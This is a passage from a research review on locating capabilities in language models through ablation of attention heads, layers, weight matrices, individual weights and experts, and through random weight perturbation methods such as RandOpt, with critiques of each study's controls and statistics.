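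The swearing test used 12 prompts, and the researchers had also used half of them to find the heads. Counting swear words can't distinguish a model that has lost the vocabulary from one that has become more reluctant to use it. Results also varied greatly between random seeds. In Qwen2.5 14B, the average loss was 33 points, with a standard deviation of 30.

### Two heads that fetch the numbers

Most of the mathematics effect in Llama 3.1 8B comes from two heads, L16H21 and L15H13 (head 21 in layer 16 and head 13 in layer 15, counting from zero). Removing only these two lowered the GSM8K score by 35 points.

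Researchers using a different method had already found both heads. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how the closely related Llama 3 8B completes short arithmetic problems such as "226 − 68 =". They used activation patching to replace the values of one head or MLP block at a time with those from another problem, and only a few heads had much effect. At the last position in the text, where the model must produce the answer, L16H21 attends to the first number, L15H13 to the second and L2H2 to the operator. *All for One* (2025) also found L16H21 and L15H13 among the heads that bring numbers to the last position in the same model.

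The agreement is good evidence that the search with random masks finds heads with a real function. But Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 probably share much of their training, since the head numbers match, so the agreement is not between unrelated networks.

The calculation seems to happen in the MLP blocks rather than in the heads. Nikankin and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the answer from the model's internal states, and these succeeded only at the last position and only from about layer 16 onward, where the circuit consists almost entirely of MLP blocks. Within those blocks, a small share of neurons each respond to a pattern, such as a result between 150 and 180, and raise the probability of matching answers. Without L16H21 and L15H13, these neurons no longer receive the numbers they work on.

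This also helps explain why keeping only the task-specific heads and removing most others gave poor results. In Llama 3 8B, six heads were enough to recover about 97% of the intact model's performance on addition, subtraction and division, while multiplication needed 20. But Nikankin and colleagues kept every MLP block, used prompts only four tokens long, and replaced each missing head's output with its average over other sums, which still carries the information that the text is arithmetic. Other heads presumably contribute to the reading and planning that GSM8K also requires.

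### Heads that many tasks share

The early heads that almost every task needs are what Bair and colleagues call universal heads. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after removing one such head from Llama 3.1 8B:

| Head removed | GSM8K | HumanEval | HellaSwag | MMLU | Rhyming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0H31 | −9 | −68 | −32 | −4 | −1 |
| L1H29 | −77 | −68 | −49 | −45 | +1 |
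| L1H31 | −77 | −68 | −48 | 0 | +1 |

Without L1H29, the model often repeated one sentence over and over on GSM8K. On MBPP it answered every problem with the same prime-checking function, and on HumanEval it printed only backticks. These look like failures to produce coherent text, as with the bottleneck neurons Qin and colleagues found.

"Universal" is too strong for some of these heads. Removing L1H31 destroyed performance on GSM8K and HumanEval but did not affect MMLU, and none of the three heads mattered for rhyming. If the researchers had tested only mathematics and MMLU, L1H31 would have looked entirely specific to mathematics. How specific a head appears therefore depends on which other tasks a study includes.

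The search selects heads only by the damage to the target task, so it sometimes returns universal heads. The researchers filtered these out before reporting their results, which partly explains the small losses on general benchmarks. The remaining heads are no less specific because of the filter, but the heads a task needs most are not always specific to it.

In the smaller Llama models, some heads matter mainly for one kind of test. Removing L0H14 from Llama 3.2 3B lowered MMLU from 60% to 24%, about the level of guessing. It had the same effect on WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, whose questions are structured much like MMLU's. But GSM8K, HellaSwag and ARC Challenge hardly changed. ARC Challenge also consists of multiple-choice science questions, so the model can't have lost its scientific knowledge or its general ability to choose between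 options. The model probably uses the head to handle the particular way MMLU and WMDP present their questions. Someone who had tested only those two benchmarks could easily have concluded that the head stores the model's knowledge.

Llama 3.1 8B has no such head, and its specialist knowledge was hard to localise. Removing the top five heads for each WMDP subject lowered the biology score by 0.5 points, chemistry by 3.2 and cybersecurity by 2.6, and none of the search methods found heads whose removal did much more damage. This is discouraging for efforts to make models safer by deleting dangerous knowledge. The knowledge may be spread over many heads, or it may be mainly in the MLP blocks, which this method does not alter.

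### Specificity under stricter controls

Removing chosen heads can have a larger effect on a task than removing random heads, but that effect may not be specific to the task. Huang looked for the five heads in GPT-2 small that matter most to copying a repeated sequence of words, using half of the examples to choose the heads and the other half to test them. Removing the five lowered the log-probability of the right answer by an average of 0.41 per head, compared with 0.03 for random heads and 0.05 for random heads from the same layers. None of 1,000 random sets of either kind had as large an effect as the chosen five.

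To test specificity, Huang subtracted the loss on addition problems from the loss on copying. GPT-2 small already got every addition problem wrong, so further damage could appear only in the log-probability. About 8% of random sets had a difference at least as large as that of the five heads. In a larger rerun planned in advance, the figure was 27%. Four of the five heads were in the first two layers, where Bair and colleagues found most of their universal heads. In DistilGPT2, a smaller related model, the chosen heads did pass the specificity test.

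Bair and colleagues report much larger and more selective effects, so GPT-2's failure doesn't undermine their mathematics result. But it does suggest they could add a stricter comparison, using random heads from layers 12 to 16, where most of the mathematics heads in Llama 3.1 8B are. Their random heads came from anywhere in the model.

### How stable the lists are

Bair and colleagues publish the top five heads for each task in Llama 3.1 8B from four searches: greedy, single pass, and the Lasso with random or stratified masks. Only one or two heads per task appear in all four lists: L15H13 and L16H21 for GSM8K, L24H31 for MBPP, L11H2 for swearing, and L0H29 for rhyming.

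They also measured recall, the share of the top heads from the single pass that the Lasso also found. For GSM8K, the Lasso recovered on average half of the top two heads and a third of the top five with 100 masks. With 300 masks, these figures rose to 67% and 53%. Since the test used 100 questions, each accuracy measurement has a standard error of about four points. A 30-point drop from masking a head is therefore easy to detect, but a 3-point drop usually isn't.

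The remaining heads on a list therefore need confirmation before anyone interprets them. For example, L14H12 appears on the stratified lists for both swearing and rhyming, but Nikankin and colleagues place the head with that number in the circuits for addition, subtraction and multiplication. The published lists also contain errors. The WMDP heads listed for Llama 3.2 3B are the same as those for the 8B model and include some in layers that the smaller model doesn't have.

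Bair and colleagues' results don't clearly support their conclusion that larger models localise capabilities more strongly. Removing five heads lowered the GSM8K scores of the 8B, 3B and 1B Llama models by 52%, 62% and 69% of their intact values, so the smaller models lost proportionally more. The models are also hard to compare because five heads are 0.5% of the heads in the 8B model and 1% in the 1B model.

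### When two heads can replace each other

Redundancy can hide a part from all of these searches. Suppose heads A and B can each do the same job, so that the model loses 40 points of accuracy only if both are missing. Let *z*<sub>A</sub> be 1 if head A is removed and 0 otherwise, and likewise for B. Then

change in accuracy = −40 · *z*<sub>A</sub> · *z*<sub>B</sub>

Removing A alone changes nothing, and neither does removing B alone. A pass over single heads would give both an importance of zero.

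Now suppose a researcher fits an additive regression to results from random masks that each remove 10% of the heads. When a mask removes A, there is a 10% chance that it also removes B, so the average loss is 4 points. When A is present, there is no loss. The regression therefore gives A an effect of −4, and by the same reasoning B also gets −4. These estimates predict a loss of about 8 points from removing both, one fifth of the true loss.

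Smaller masks make the problem worse. At 2%, the setting used for GSM8K in Llama 3.1 8B, each head's effect would be −0.8, which noise would hide or the Lasso's penalty would shrink to zero. About one mask in 2,500 would remove both heads, so 100 masks would probably never show the loss. Larger masks would show it more often, but they would also badly damage the rest of the model.

A method that models interactions can in principle find such pairs. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) fit decision trees to the results of random knockouts and extracted the combinations of heads that matter jointly. They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with MMLU's US history questions, searching three layers (96 heads) at a time. Each mask removed about half of these heads, so both heads in any given pair were missing in about a quarter of the masks. Models pruned using the results were more accurate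 than those pruned using the Lasso. Interactions, especially between heads in the same layer, accounted for more of the results in the deeper layers.

ProxySPEX needs far more data, with 5,000 masks for each group of three layers. Bair and colleagues compared it with their own Lasso method on GSM8K, but gave it only 500 masks and a single group, layers 14 to 16, which contains L15H13 and L16H21. The drop in score was nearly the same, 42 points with ProxySPEX and 41 with the Lasso. They argue that modeling interactions is therefore unnecessary for finding mathematics heads. The result shows that the Lasso is enough to find two heads that each have a large effect on their own, but leaves open whether it misses redundant heads.

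Restoring heads instead of removing them also exposes redundancy. In the example, if both A and B are off, switching on either one brings back all 40 points. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) tested both methods on a toy transformer with two heads. Searches that remove parts find both heads when the task needs both, or when their effects add up, but can miss one when either is enough. Searches that restore parts can miss one when the task needs both.

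The Llama results also show signs of redundancy. In the greedy searches for both GSM8K and Arithmetic, L18H18 was the third head chosen, after L15H13 and L16H21 had been removed. It isn't among the top five heads on any of the other lists for these tasks. L18H18 may matter mainly when the other two are missing, either as a backup or through the self-repair that researchers have observed in damaged models. With so few runs, this could also be chance, but both datasets led to the same head.

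### Heads whose removal helps

The regression can also give a head a positive effect, meaning the model does better without it. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*, looked for such heads in three models of about three billion parameters. They tested every head alone, took the ten best candidates, tried all combinations of up to three, and measured the best combination on new questions.

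Removing heads improved performance in all 12 combinations of model and task. The largest gain was on Arithmetic in Hugging Face's SmolLM3, from 70.4% to 83.5% accuracy. Llama 3.2 3B gained 6.3 points on Arithmetic and 5.2 on MBPP. Most other gains were between one and three points. The researchers didn't examine what the removed heads do, so some of the gains may come from better-formed answers. Still, a head can strongly affect a task by interfering with it, so a search for the largest effects in either direction would mix such heads with those the task needs.

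They also built a small mathematical model to show how training could produce an interfering head. Two tasks share an input *U*, which the network should ignore on the first task and multiply by *a* on the second. With a weight of *w* on *U*, the squared error that *U* adds is *w*² on the first task and (*w* − *a*)² on the second. Training on both tasks equally leads to *w* = *a*/2, which leaves an added error of *a*²/4 on each task.

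The network has three heads, each of which can use every input. Starting from small random weights, gradient descent concentrates the use of *U* in one head. If that head does nothing else, removing it sets *w* to zero. The error on the first task then falls from *a*²/4 to zero, while the error on the second rises from *a*²/4 to *a*².

In this model, the random starting weights alone determine which head ends up with *U*, and each head is equally likely. A second training run could produce a network with the same skills and the same degree of localisation, but with the function in a different head.

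## Comparing layers, weight matrices and single weights

Researchers have damaged parts larger and smaller than an attention head, from single weights to whole layers, each of which contains about 218 million weights in Llama 3.1 8B. The size of the part strongly affects where a capability seems to be. Mathematics looks concentrated in one or two layers when researchers remove whole layers, but evenly distributed over the network when they pick out single weights.

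### One layer at a time

In *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) took each layer of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B in turn and set all its attention and MLP weights to zero, so that the layer added nothing to the residual stream. They tested each damaged model on 1,000 problems from GSM8K, the 500 problems of MATH500, and 1,000 factual questions from TriviaQA.

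Removing layer 23 from Qwen, or layer 15 or 18 from Llama, cut accuracy in mathematics by 60–80%. On TriviaQA, the largest loss was 10–30%, depending on the model. The TriviaQA range must exclude the first layers, because the models no longer wrote coherent text without layer 1 in Qwen or the first two layers in Llama.

The same layers were critical in four versions of each model: the base model and three versions trained further on instructions, on a stronger model's answers, or by reinforcement learning. They were also the same at all five levels of problem difficulty. Nepal and colleagues conclude that pre-training determines which layers matter for mathematics and that later training doesn't change this.

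The experiment uses the other layers, which are the same size, and TriviaQA as controls. Comparison with the other layers shows that layer 23 matters more to mathematics than an arbitrary layer does. TriviaQA is a weaker control because a trivia question needs one recalled fact, while a word problem needs several correct steps in a row. If removing a layer lowers the chance of getting any single step right from 99% to 80%, accuracy on one-step questions falls by 19%, while accuracy on five-step problems falls from 95% to 33%, a relative loss of 65%. The same damage to each step can therefore produce both losses, which are within the reported ranges.

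If this were the whole explanation, performance on TriviaQA should drop most at the same layers as performance on mathematics. Nepal and colleagues found that it varied only slightly from layer to layer, which is some evidence against it. But they didn't test a multi-step task without numbers, such as logic puzzles, so their results don't show whether the critical layers are specific to mathematics or serve long chains of reasoning in general.

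The sample answers suggest that these layers help with calculation more than with planning a solution. One question asks how many hours it takes to read 120 pages at 8 pages per 20 minutes. Without layer 23, Qwen still set up the right steps but worked out 120/0.4 as 2,400 instead of 300. Without layer 15, Llama also followed a sensible plan but gave 20/8 as 4.

This fits what the studies of single heads found. Layer 15 contains L15H13, one of Llama's two number-fetching heads, and Nikankin and colleagues located the calculation in MLP blocks from about layer 16 onward. Nepal and colleagues found that zeroing only the MLP block of layer 18 caused about as large a loss as zeroing the whole layer, while zeroing only its attention heads did little harm. Oddly, they don't name layer 16, which contains the other number-fetching head, as critical.

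They also clustered the vectors of a long prompt's tokens at every layer and measured how much the clusters agreed with those at the first layer. For mathematics, the agreement fell sharply around layers 20 to 25 in Qwen and 13 to 18 in Llama, ranges that include the critical layers. For TriviaQA, it hardly changed. They used only one prompt per task and note that the trivia prompt probably contained less varied tokens, so they treat the result as a source of hypotheses.

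### One matrix at a time

Roll and colleagues damaged one matrix (query, key, value, output, gate, up or down) in one layer at a time. They zeroed each weight in the matrix with a probability of 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, which they call the severity. They made 2,528 lesions this way in five models of about a billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families.

Each damaged model responded to 20 prompts, such as requests to describe a scene or repeat a sentence. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked each response for 21 symptoms, including unclear meaning, missing function words and repetition. A lesion's symptom profile consists of the shares of responses with each symptom.

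After damage to MLP matrices, 59.4% of responses showed at least one symptom, compared with 56.8% after damage to attention matrices. For lesions matched by model, layer and severity, the straight-line distance between the average symptom profiles for the two matrix types, treated as vectors, was 3.73 percentage points. This is about as much as the change from one severity to the next. For completely zeroed matrices, the distance was 8.05 points.

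This difference is small but unlikely to be due to chance. Of the 35 ways to split the seven matrices into a group of three and a group of four, the split between MLP and attention separated the profiles the most. However, a single lesion's profile is a poor guide to whether the lesion was in an MLP or attention matrix. A classifier using these profiles was right only 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

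Many of the symptoms weren't caused by the lesions. When the models wrote connected text, the average rate of repetition, stock phrases and drifting off topic was 32.3% in the intact models and 33.4% in the lesioned ones. The models always generated the most probable token, which makes loops more likely even without damage.

The link between symptoms and the kind of damage is also uncertain. Roll and colleagues report that MLP damage made the text vaguer and more formulaic, while attention damage harmed fluency and word forms more. A second language model's scores for a sample of the same responses showed a difference of similar size, but the pattern of symptoms was, if anything, reversed (cosine similarity −0.38).

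Lesions of the same severity can also do different amounts of damage. In Gemma 3 1B, for example, a gate matrix has about 27 times as many weights as a key matrix. The researchers therefore paired MLP and attention lesions that changed the model's next-token predictions by the same amount. The paired profiles still differed by a median of 28 points, but profiles based on only 20 responses are noisy. In a separate check, two random masks on the same matrix gave profiles nearly as far apart (0.135) as masks on different matrices (0.173).

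The gate and up matrices in layer 7 of Qwen2.5 3B allow a better-matched comparison because they have the same size and shape. Zeroing 75% of the gate matrix lowered accuracy on a syntax test by 52.5 points, while zeroing 75% of the up matrix had almost no effect. Neither the number of weights nor the layer can explain this difference.

The effect of a lesion also depended on its depth. Missing words were most common after damage to the earliest layers, and unclear meaning was most common after damage in the first half of the network. False starts and garbled words peaked with damage about 60% of the way through. Lesions beyond about 70% had almost no effect on the symptoms, yet Qwen2.5 7B's critical layer for mathematics is layer 23 of 28, about 82% of the way through.

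Roll and colleagues and Nepal and colleagues both tested Qwen2.5 7B. Roll and colleagues found no detectable symptoms after damaging a single layer. When they damaged several layers at 25% severity, gate lesions led to repetition loops in 41% of responses and key lesions in only 2%. Nepal and colleagues destroyed most of the model's mathematical ability by removing one layer, but reported that its writing stayed fluent. The single-layer results are compatible because a checklist of language symptoms won't detect wrong sums in fluent sentences.

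### Scoring single weights

In 2024, Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Math Neurosurgery*, introduced a method called MathNeuro that looks for individual weights specific to mathematics. It works as follows:

1. Run mathematics problems through the model and add up the Wanda score (size times input norm) of every weight *W*<sub>ij</sub>, which connects input *j* to output *i*, over all the problems.
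2. Score the same weights on a different task, either MMLU or the reading comprehension test RACE.
3. In every layer, list the top *K*% of weights for each task.
4. From the mathematics list, remove every weight that is also on the other list.
5. Set the remaining weights to zero, or multiply them by a number slightly above one.

A weight has the same size in both tasks, so its two scores can differ only because its input is more active in one task than in the other. Let *A*<sub>j</sub> be the summed norm of input *j* on mathematics and *B*<sub>j</sub> its summed norm on the other task. If *t*<sub>A</sub> and *t*<sub>B</sub> are the lowest scores that still make the two lists, the method selects a weight when

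*t*<sub>A</sub>/*A*<sub>j</sub> ≤ |*W*<sub>ij</sub>| < *t*<sub>B</sub>/*B*<sub>j</sub>

MathNeuro therefore selects weights of medium size on inputs that are unusually active in mathematical text. It tends to discard the largest weights on those inputs because they score highly on both tasks. The selected weights distinguish mathematics from the other task, but they may not be the ones that matter most to mathematics.

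In the chat version of Llama 3.2 1B, the method worked best with *K* at 15%. At that setting, it selected 1.51% of the model's weights when the other task was MMLU and 1.84% when it was RACE. More than four fifths of the top weights for mathematics were also among the top weights for the other task. The selections from two random samples of at least 100 problems overlapped by about 95%.

Zeroing the selected weights destroyed the model's performance on GSM8K. Its scores on MMLU and RACE fell about as much as they did after zeroing the same number of random weights. When Christ and colleagues skipped the filtering step and zeroed all the top weights for mathematics, performance collapsed on every task. They found the same pattern in five models of 1 to 8 billion parameters.

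Answer format may explain part of this contrast. GSM8K requires a long written solution, while MMLU, RACE and most of the other tests without mathematics are multiple choice. After the damage, the 1B model's sample answer to a GSM8K problem was incoherent, so the model may have lost the ability to write a long chain of steps. But the damage also lowered scores on MathQA, which is multiple choice. A long written task without mathematics would have been a useful further control.

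Multiplying the selected weights by 1.1, or by 1.01 in the 8B model, raised GSM8K accuracy by three to six percentage points. This is weaker evidence than the removals because the researchers used the same 200 test questions throughout, which gives a standard error of about three points, and reported the best of several settings. Scaling up random weights also helped in some models.

The selected weights were spread about evenly over the layers, and Christ and colleagues infer that mathematics isn't concentrated in a few layers. But the method itself produces much of this evenness. It takes the same share of weights from every layer for both tasks, so the number selected can vary only with the overlap between the two tasks' lists. Even a layer that contributed nothing to mathematics would supply some weights.

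For this reason, the even distribution doesn't contradict the critical layers that Nepal and colleagues found. Zeroing MathNeuro's weights in one layer at a time could test whether the two results agree. If mathematics performance drops most when the weights in layers 15 and 18 of Llama 3.1 8B are zeroed, both methods identify the same layers.

### What a random set of equal size controls for

In the MathNeuro experiments, the random control rules out the possibility that removing any 1.5% of the weights would destroy GSM8K performance, but it matches only the number of weights. A random set consists mostly of weights that are small or have small inputs, while MathNeuro chooses from the top 15%, so removing its set should do more harm in general.

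A fairer control would use weights with equally high scores. The method could also select weights that matter for RACE but not for mathematics. If zeroing those weights reduced performance on RACE but not on GSM8K, the two experiments would form a double dissociation.

How the missing weights are arranged matters too. Roll and colleagues compared whole matrices with random sets of equal size in the first 13 layers of Gemma 3 1B:

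| Weights set to zero | Number | Average response length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 27.4 |
| All key matrices | 3.8 million | 2.9 |
| Random weights | 3.8 million | 27.3 |
| All gate matrices | 103.5 million | 1.0 |
| Random weights | 103.5 million | 36.3 |

The 3.8 million random weights are scattered over many matrices, so each matrix stays nearly complete. Zeroing a whole key matrix makes every position match the query equally well, so the heads in that layer can no longer select where to take information from. A large gap between the effects of zeroing a whole matrix and a scattered set therefore doesn't show that the matrix has a special role. Comparing the matrix with another whole matrix of the same size avoids this problem, as in the gate and up comparison in Qwen2.5 3B.

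The gap also depends on the measure. The key matrices and the random sets hardly differed in the number of symptoms they caused when removed. At least one symptom appeared in 80% of responses after the key matrices were removed, and in 83% after random weights were removed. A response of only two or three words can be counted as having one symptom, the same as a long response that drifts off topic.

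### Weights linked to ten abilities

Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Profiling*, damaged individual weights to find out which abilities a benchmark requires. They defined ten abilities, such as deductive reasoning, quantitative reasoning and long-term knowledge recall, and had a language model write 2,000 four-option questions for each. For each ability, they scored every weight by multiplying its size by the size of its gradient on that ability's questions, then zeroed the 1.024% of MLP weights with the highest scores. This gave ten damaged versions of each model, which they tested on ten benchmarks.

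Their Ability Impact Score equals 1 − *c*, where *c* is the chance-corrected score, so a value of 0.1 means a loss of 10%.

The abilities didn't correspond closely to the benchmarks. In Llama 3.1 8B, zeroing the weights for quantitative reasoning lowered the GSM8K score by 6.0%, less than zeroing those for long-term knowledge (9.1%) or semantic relationships (8.7%). Kim and colleagues conclude that benchmarks require a mixture of abilities that isn't evident from their names. Another possible explanation is that the selected weights aren't specific to the abilities they were chosen for.

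The averages over all ten removals favour the second reading:

| Benchmark | How the model answers | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Writes code | 19% |
| MBPP | Writes code | 11% |
| NQ-Open (factual questions) | Writes an answer | 7% |
| GSM8K | Writes an answer | 7% |
| BIG-Bench Logical Deduction | Chooses | 4% |
| CommonsenseQA | Chooses | 4% |
| HellaSwag | Chooses | 3% |
| ARC Challenge | Chooses | 2% |
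| WinoGrande | Chooses | 1% |
| LogiQA (logic questions) | Chooses | 1% |

Scores fell more on all four benchmarks with written answers than on any of the six multiple-choice ones. One would expect this whichever weights the researchers removed, because answer formats differ in fragility. Differences between benchmarks alone account for about three quarters of the variance in the 100 scores, and much of the rest comes from HumanEval.

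The exact values may be unreliable because two of the study's tables conflict. In one, removing the weights for contextual recall lowered NQ-Open accuracy from 17.9% to 12.0%, a relative loss of 33%. The other lists the same loss as 8.8%.

Kim and colleagues compare each ability with the other nine but report no results for a random set of weights of equal size, so we can't tell how much of the typical loss would come from zeroing any 1% of the MLP weights. They found that attention weights are much more sensitive. When they zeroed the top 1.024% of all weights for contextual recall, including those in attention, GSM8K accuracy fell from 77% to 10%. It fell only to 74% when they left attention intact. They therefore zeroed weights only in MLP blocks, so the profiles don't show how an ability depends on attention weights.

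### Experts and entangled deficits

Mixture-of-experts models have a more modular design. Each layer has many small MLP blocks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. OLMoE has 16 layers with 64 experts each and uses eight experts per token in each layer. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared OLMoE with OLMo, a dense model, in which every token passes through the same full MLP block in each layer.

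They looked for parts of the models linked to Broca's aphasia, which causes halting, ungrammatical speech, and Wernicke's aphasia, which causes fluent speech that makes little sense. They trained each model further on transcripts from patients with one disorder. Then they added up gradient times weight for every expert in OLMoE and for small groups of MLP neurons in OLMo. They disabled the top 2%, about 20 of OLMoE's 1,024 experts, and gave the models a text version of a clinical aphasia test.

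In both models, disabling these parts caused more systematic, aphasia-like deficits than disabling a random set of equal size. Wang and colleagues also found it easier to link deficits to particular parts in the mixture-of-experts model than in the other model.

The random control is weak here because the selected experts are probably used more often than random ones. Experts that the router uses often accumulate more gradient, and losing them does more harm whatever their function. A better control would pick random experts that the router uses about as often as the selected ones. The researchers raise the possibility that routing accounts for some of the apparent localisation in such models.

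Separate disorders also don't imply that a model has separate parts. In *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026), researchers searched for attention heads whose removal made a model's retelling of Cinderella, or its instructions for making a sandwich, resemble the speech of a patient with a target disorder. They measured the resemblance with a classifier trained on real transcripts. They ranked the heads by their individual effects, removed more and more of them until the classifier gave the target disorder a probability above 50%, and then restored any that weren't needed. This worked in 54 of 66 combinations of model, task and target disorder.

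The heads for the two disorders overlapped heavily. For the same model and task, a median of 54% of the heads in the smaller of the Broca and Wernicke sets were also in the larger one. In total, the sets shared three times as many heads as chance would predict. When removing a head made the text more Broca-like, it usually made it more Wernicke-like too (rank correlation 0.93).

The lesions also damaged most models' answers to new prompts, but the Broca and Wernicke lesions produced the intended disorder in only 1 of 184 answers. The search had fitted each set of heads to a single answer, so it found a way to produce that answer rather than a general mechanism for grammar or meaning.

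The researchers had more success with a direction in the model's activations. They took the average difference between the activations for patients' transcripts and those for healthy speakers' transcripts, and added it to an intact model's residual stream while it generated text. In the models they compared directly, this produced the intended disorder in 67 of 153 answers to new prompts, while the lesions did so in 1 of 139. The directions for the two disorders were similar, with median cosine similarities of 0.79 to 0.90, but the small difference between them was enough to tell the disorders apart.

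## Counting the random perturbations that improve a task

Adding random noise to a model's weights sometimes raises its score on a task. The share of noisy copies that outperform the original estimates how common better weight settings are near the trained weights. But each point in the space of weight settings represents an entire model, so a high concentration of better settings near the trained weights need not correspond to any particular part of the network.

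### Solution density

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, define a task's solution density as the probability that noise raises the score by at least a margin *m*:

*δ*(*m*) = P[*s*(*θ* + *ε*) ≥ *s*(*θ*) + *m*], with *ε* ~ N(0, *σ*²*I*)

Here *θ* is the vector of all weights, *s* is the task score, and *ε* is noise with the same standard deviation *σ* for every weight, as in the basin experiments. They used *σ* = 0.001 and sampled answers at temperature 1, which means drawing each token according to its probability.

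In the chat versions of Qwen2.5, solution density rose with model size at every margin tested. With a margin of zero, the share of 500 noisy copies that matched or beat the original on GSM8K rose from 0% for the 0.5B model to 64% for the 32B model. The share rose from 8% to 60% on Countdown, a puzzle where the model must combine given numbers into an equation that reaches a target. Gan and Isola compare finding better parameter settings near a small model to finding a needle in a haystack, and say that large models sit in a "thicket" of such settings.

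They found a similar pattern in a small network that predicts how a curve continues. After the network was trained on a mixture of waves, lines and other shapes, some of 1,000 noisy copies continued a straight line much better than the original did. When the network was untrained, no nearby copy was useful, and a network trained only on lines had nothing left to improve. They infer that thickets need varied training data, but leave open whether varied data also causes them in language models.

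### Specialists or generalists

Noise that helps with one task could help with all of them, or it could help with one at the expense of others. To find out which, Gan and Isola scored 500 noisy copies on seven tasks covering mathematics, programming, putting the sentences of a story in order, and classifying chemical reactions. They ranked the copies on each task and calculated the correlation between the rankings for every pair of tasks. Their measure of disagreement, the spectral discordance, is

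*D* = 1 − (average correlation between two tasks)

*D* is 0 if every task ranks the copies identically and 1 if the rankings are unrelated. With seven tasks, it can't exceed 7/6. *D* also rose with model size, and the paper concludes that the good copies near a large model are specialists.

Measurement error can also push *D* towards 1. Suppose only a share *r* of the variance in each task's scores comes from real differences between the copies, and the rest is measurement error. The observed correlation is then about *r* times the true one. If all the copies were pure generalists, with a true correlation of 1, and *r* were 0.2, *D* would still be about 0.8. Larger models have wider basins, so random weight changes of the same size probably create smaller real differences between their copies. *D* could therefore rise with model size even if there were no specialists. Scoring each copy twice,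 on separate questions, would give an estimate of *r* and help show how much measurement error raises *D*.

### Selecting copies and letting them vote

Gan and Isola turned their finding into a method called RandOpt:

1. Make 5,000 noisy copies of the model, with noise scales of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003.
2. Score every copy on 200 training questions and keep the best 50.
3. Let these 50 copies answer each new question, and take the most common answer.

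RandOpt raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B's chat version on Countdown from 10.8% to 63.6%. In most comparisons, it matched or beat standard reinforcement learning methods that used the same training computation, although some of the models trained with those methods answered each question only once.

Most of RandOpt's gain comes from having the perturbed copies vote. *Consolidating Rewarded Perturbations for LLM Post-Training* (Zhang, Yang and Kasneci, 2026) compared RandOpt's variants over 25 combinations of model and task. On average, the unperturbed models scored 41.9%, the single best copy 43.5%, and the vote of 50 copies 56.3%. If experts were common near the original weights, the best of 5,000 copies should beat the original model by more than 1.6 points.

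### Replacing the noise with output biases

In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) kept the selection and voting steps of the general recipe, which they call perturb-select-vote, but changed what they perturbed. On Countdown, the chat version of OLMo 3 7B scored 66.6% without noise and 90.8% with noise in all its weights. Noise in any single layer gave much of this gain, and noise in later layers helped most.

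They then added noise to one component of the first layer at a time. Noise in the matrices that write to the residual stream recovered the whole gain, noise in the value matrix and the MLP's input matrices recovered 96–99%, and noise in the query and key matrices recovered 85–89%. If the gain depended on finding experts in one particular part of the network, most of these restricted searches should have failed.

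Finally, they left all the weights alone and perturbed only the logits, the raw scores that the model assigns to every token in its vocabulary before it turns them into probabilities. Variant *i* uses the logits

*ℓ*<sub>i</sub> = *ℓ* + *σε*<sub>i</sub>

where *ε*<sub>i</sub> holds one random number per token. These output biases stay fixed at every step and for every question, so a variant might always slightly favour one word and avoid another. The results for OLMo 3 7B were:

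| Method | Countdown | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model, one answer | 66.6% | 63.3% |
| Noise in all weights, 1,000 copies (2,000 for Countdown) | 90.8% | 74.7% |
| Noise in all weights, 5,000 copies | 91.7% | 80.7% |
| Output biases, 1,000 variants | 90.7% | 81.3% |
| Intact model, vote over 50 sampled answers | 92.1% | 77.7% |

Output biases' lead over the weight search on MATH-500 nearly disappears when the search uses 5,000 copies. In a larger comparison with 5,000 variants of each kind, the two methods were statistically indistinguishable in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task. Biases did better in three combinations and worse in three, and none of those where they did worse involved a reasoning task.

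The two methods probably behave alike because noise in the weights affects the answer only through the logits. For small noise, the change in the logits is roughly *σJε*, where *J* lists how each logit responds to each weight. At *σ* = 0.001, this approximation reproduced 89.7% of the cases in which noise changed the most probable token. At *σ* = 0.006, it reproduced only 25.3%, so the argument applies to mild noise.

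The last row of the table is the hardest to reconcile with the original interpretation, because that method uses neither noise nor selection. Gan and Isola also tried voting over an intact model's answers, but got only 66.8% on Countdown with the same OLMo model, far below RandOpt's 85.0%. Dufour and colleagues got 92.1% at a temperature of 0.7. It isn't clear why the two results differ so much. One possible reason is that Gan and Isola used a very low temperature, at which the sampled answers would hardly vary and a vote would add little.

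Selection does help weaker models. On Countdown, Qwen2.5 1.5B scored 24.9% with voting alone, 33.2% with noise in the weights, and 40.4% with output biases.

Restricting the noise to part of the network doesn't always work this well. In *Modular Norm RandOpt*, Yoshihara and Hamade (2026) used a variant of RandOpt to raise Qwen2.5 1.5B's Countdown accuracy from 12.4% to 37.8%. When they added noise only to the attention weights or only to the MLP weights, accuracy rose to about 24%, less than half of the full gain. They kept the noise at the same strength as in the full method, whereas Dufour and colleagues tried several larger noise scales when they perturbed only the last layer. Noise confined to a small part of the network may need to be stronger to change the output as much as noise across the whole network.

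### The evidence for structure in the weights

Dufour and colleagues say that the gains don't require useful local structure in weight space, but that their findings don't rule it out. They also tested language models only up to 7 billion parameters.

Zhang and colleagues found some evidence of such structure. They divided the 50 best perturbations for a task into two halves and compared the main directions in which each half varied. These directions overlapped more than random ones should in all 25 combinations of model and task, but the average directions of the two halves agreed in only 10. Dufour and colleagues had found that pairs of selected perturbations were no more alike than random pairs. The results are compatible because two random directions in billions of dimensions are almost perpendicular, and a weak common pattern shows up only across a whole group.

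The expected overlap assumes that the noise in each weight is independent, but Gan and Isola found that their original code gave matrices of the same shape identical noise. If the overlap test used noise with the same flaw, the two halves could overlap even without any selection. Correcting the flaw hardly changed RandOpt's accuracy in their check (55.6% instead of 54.0%).

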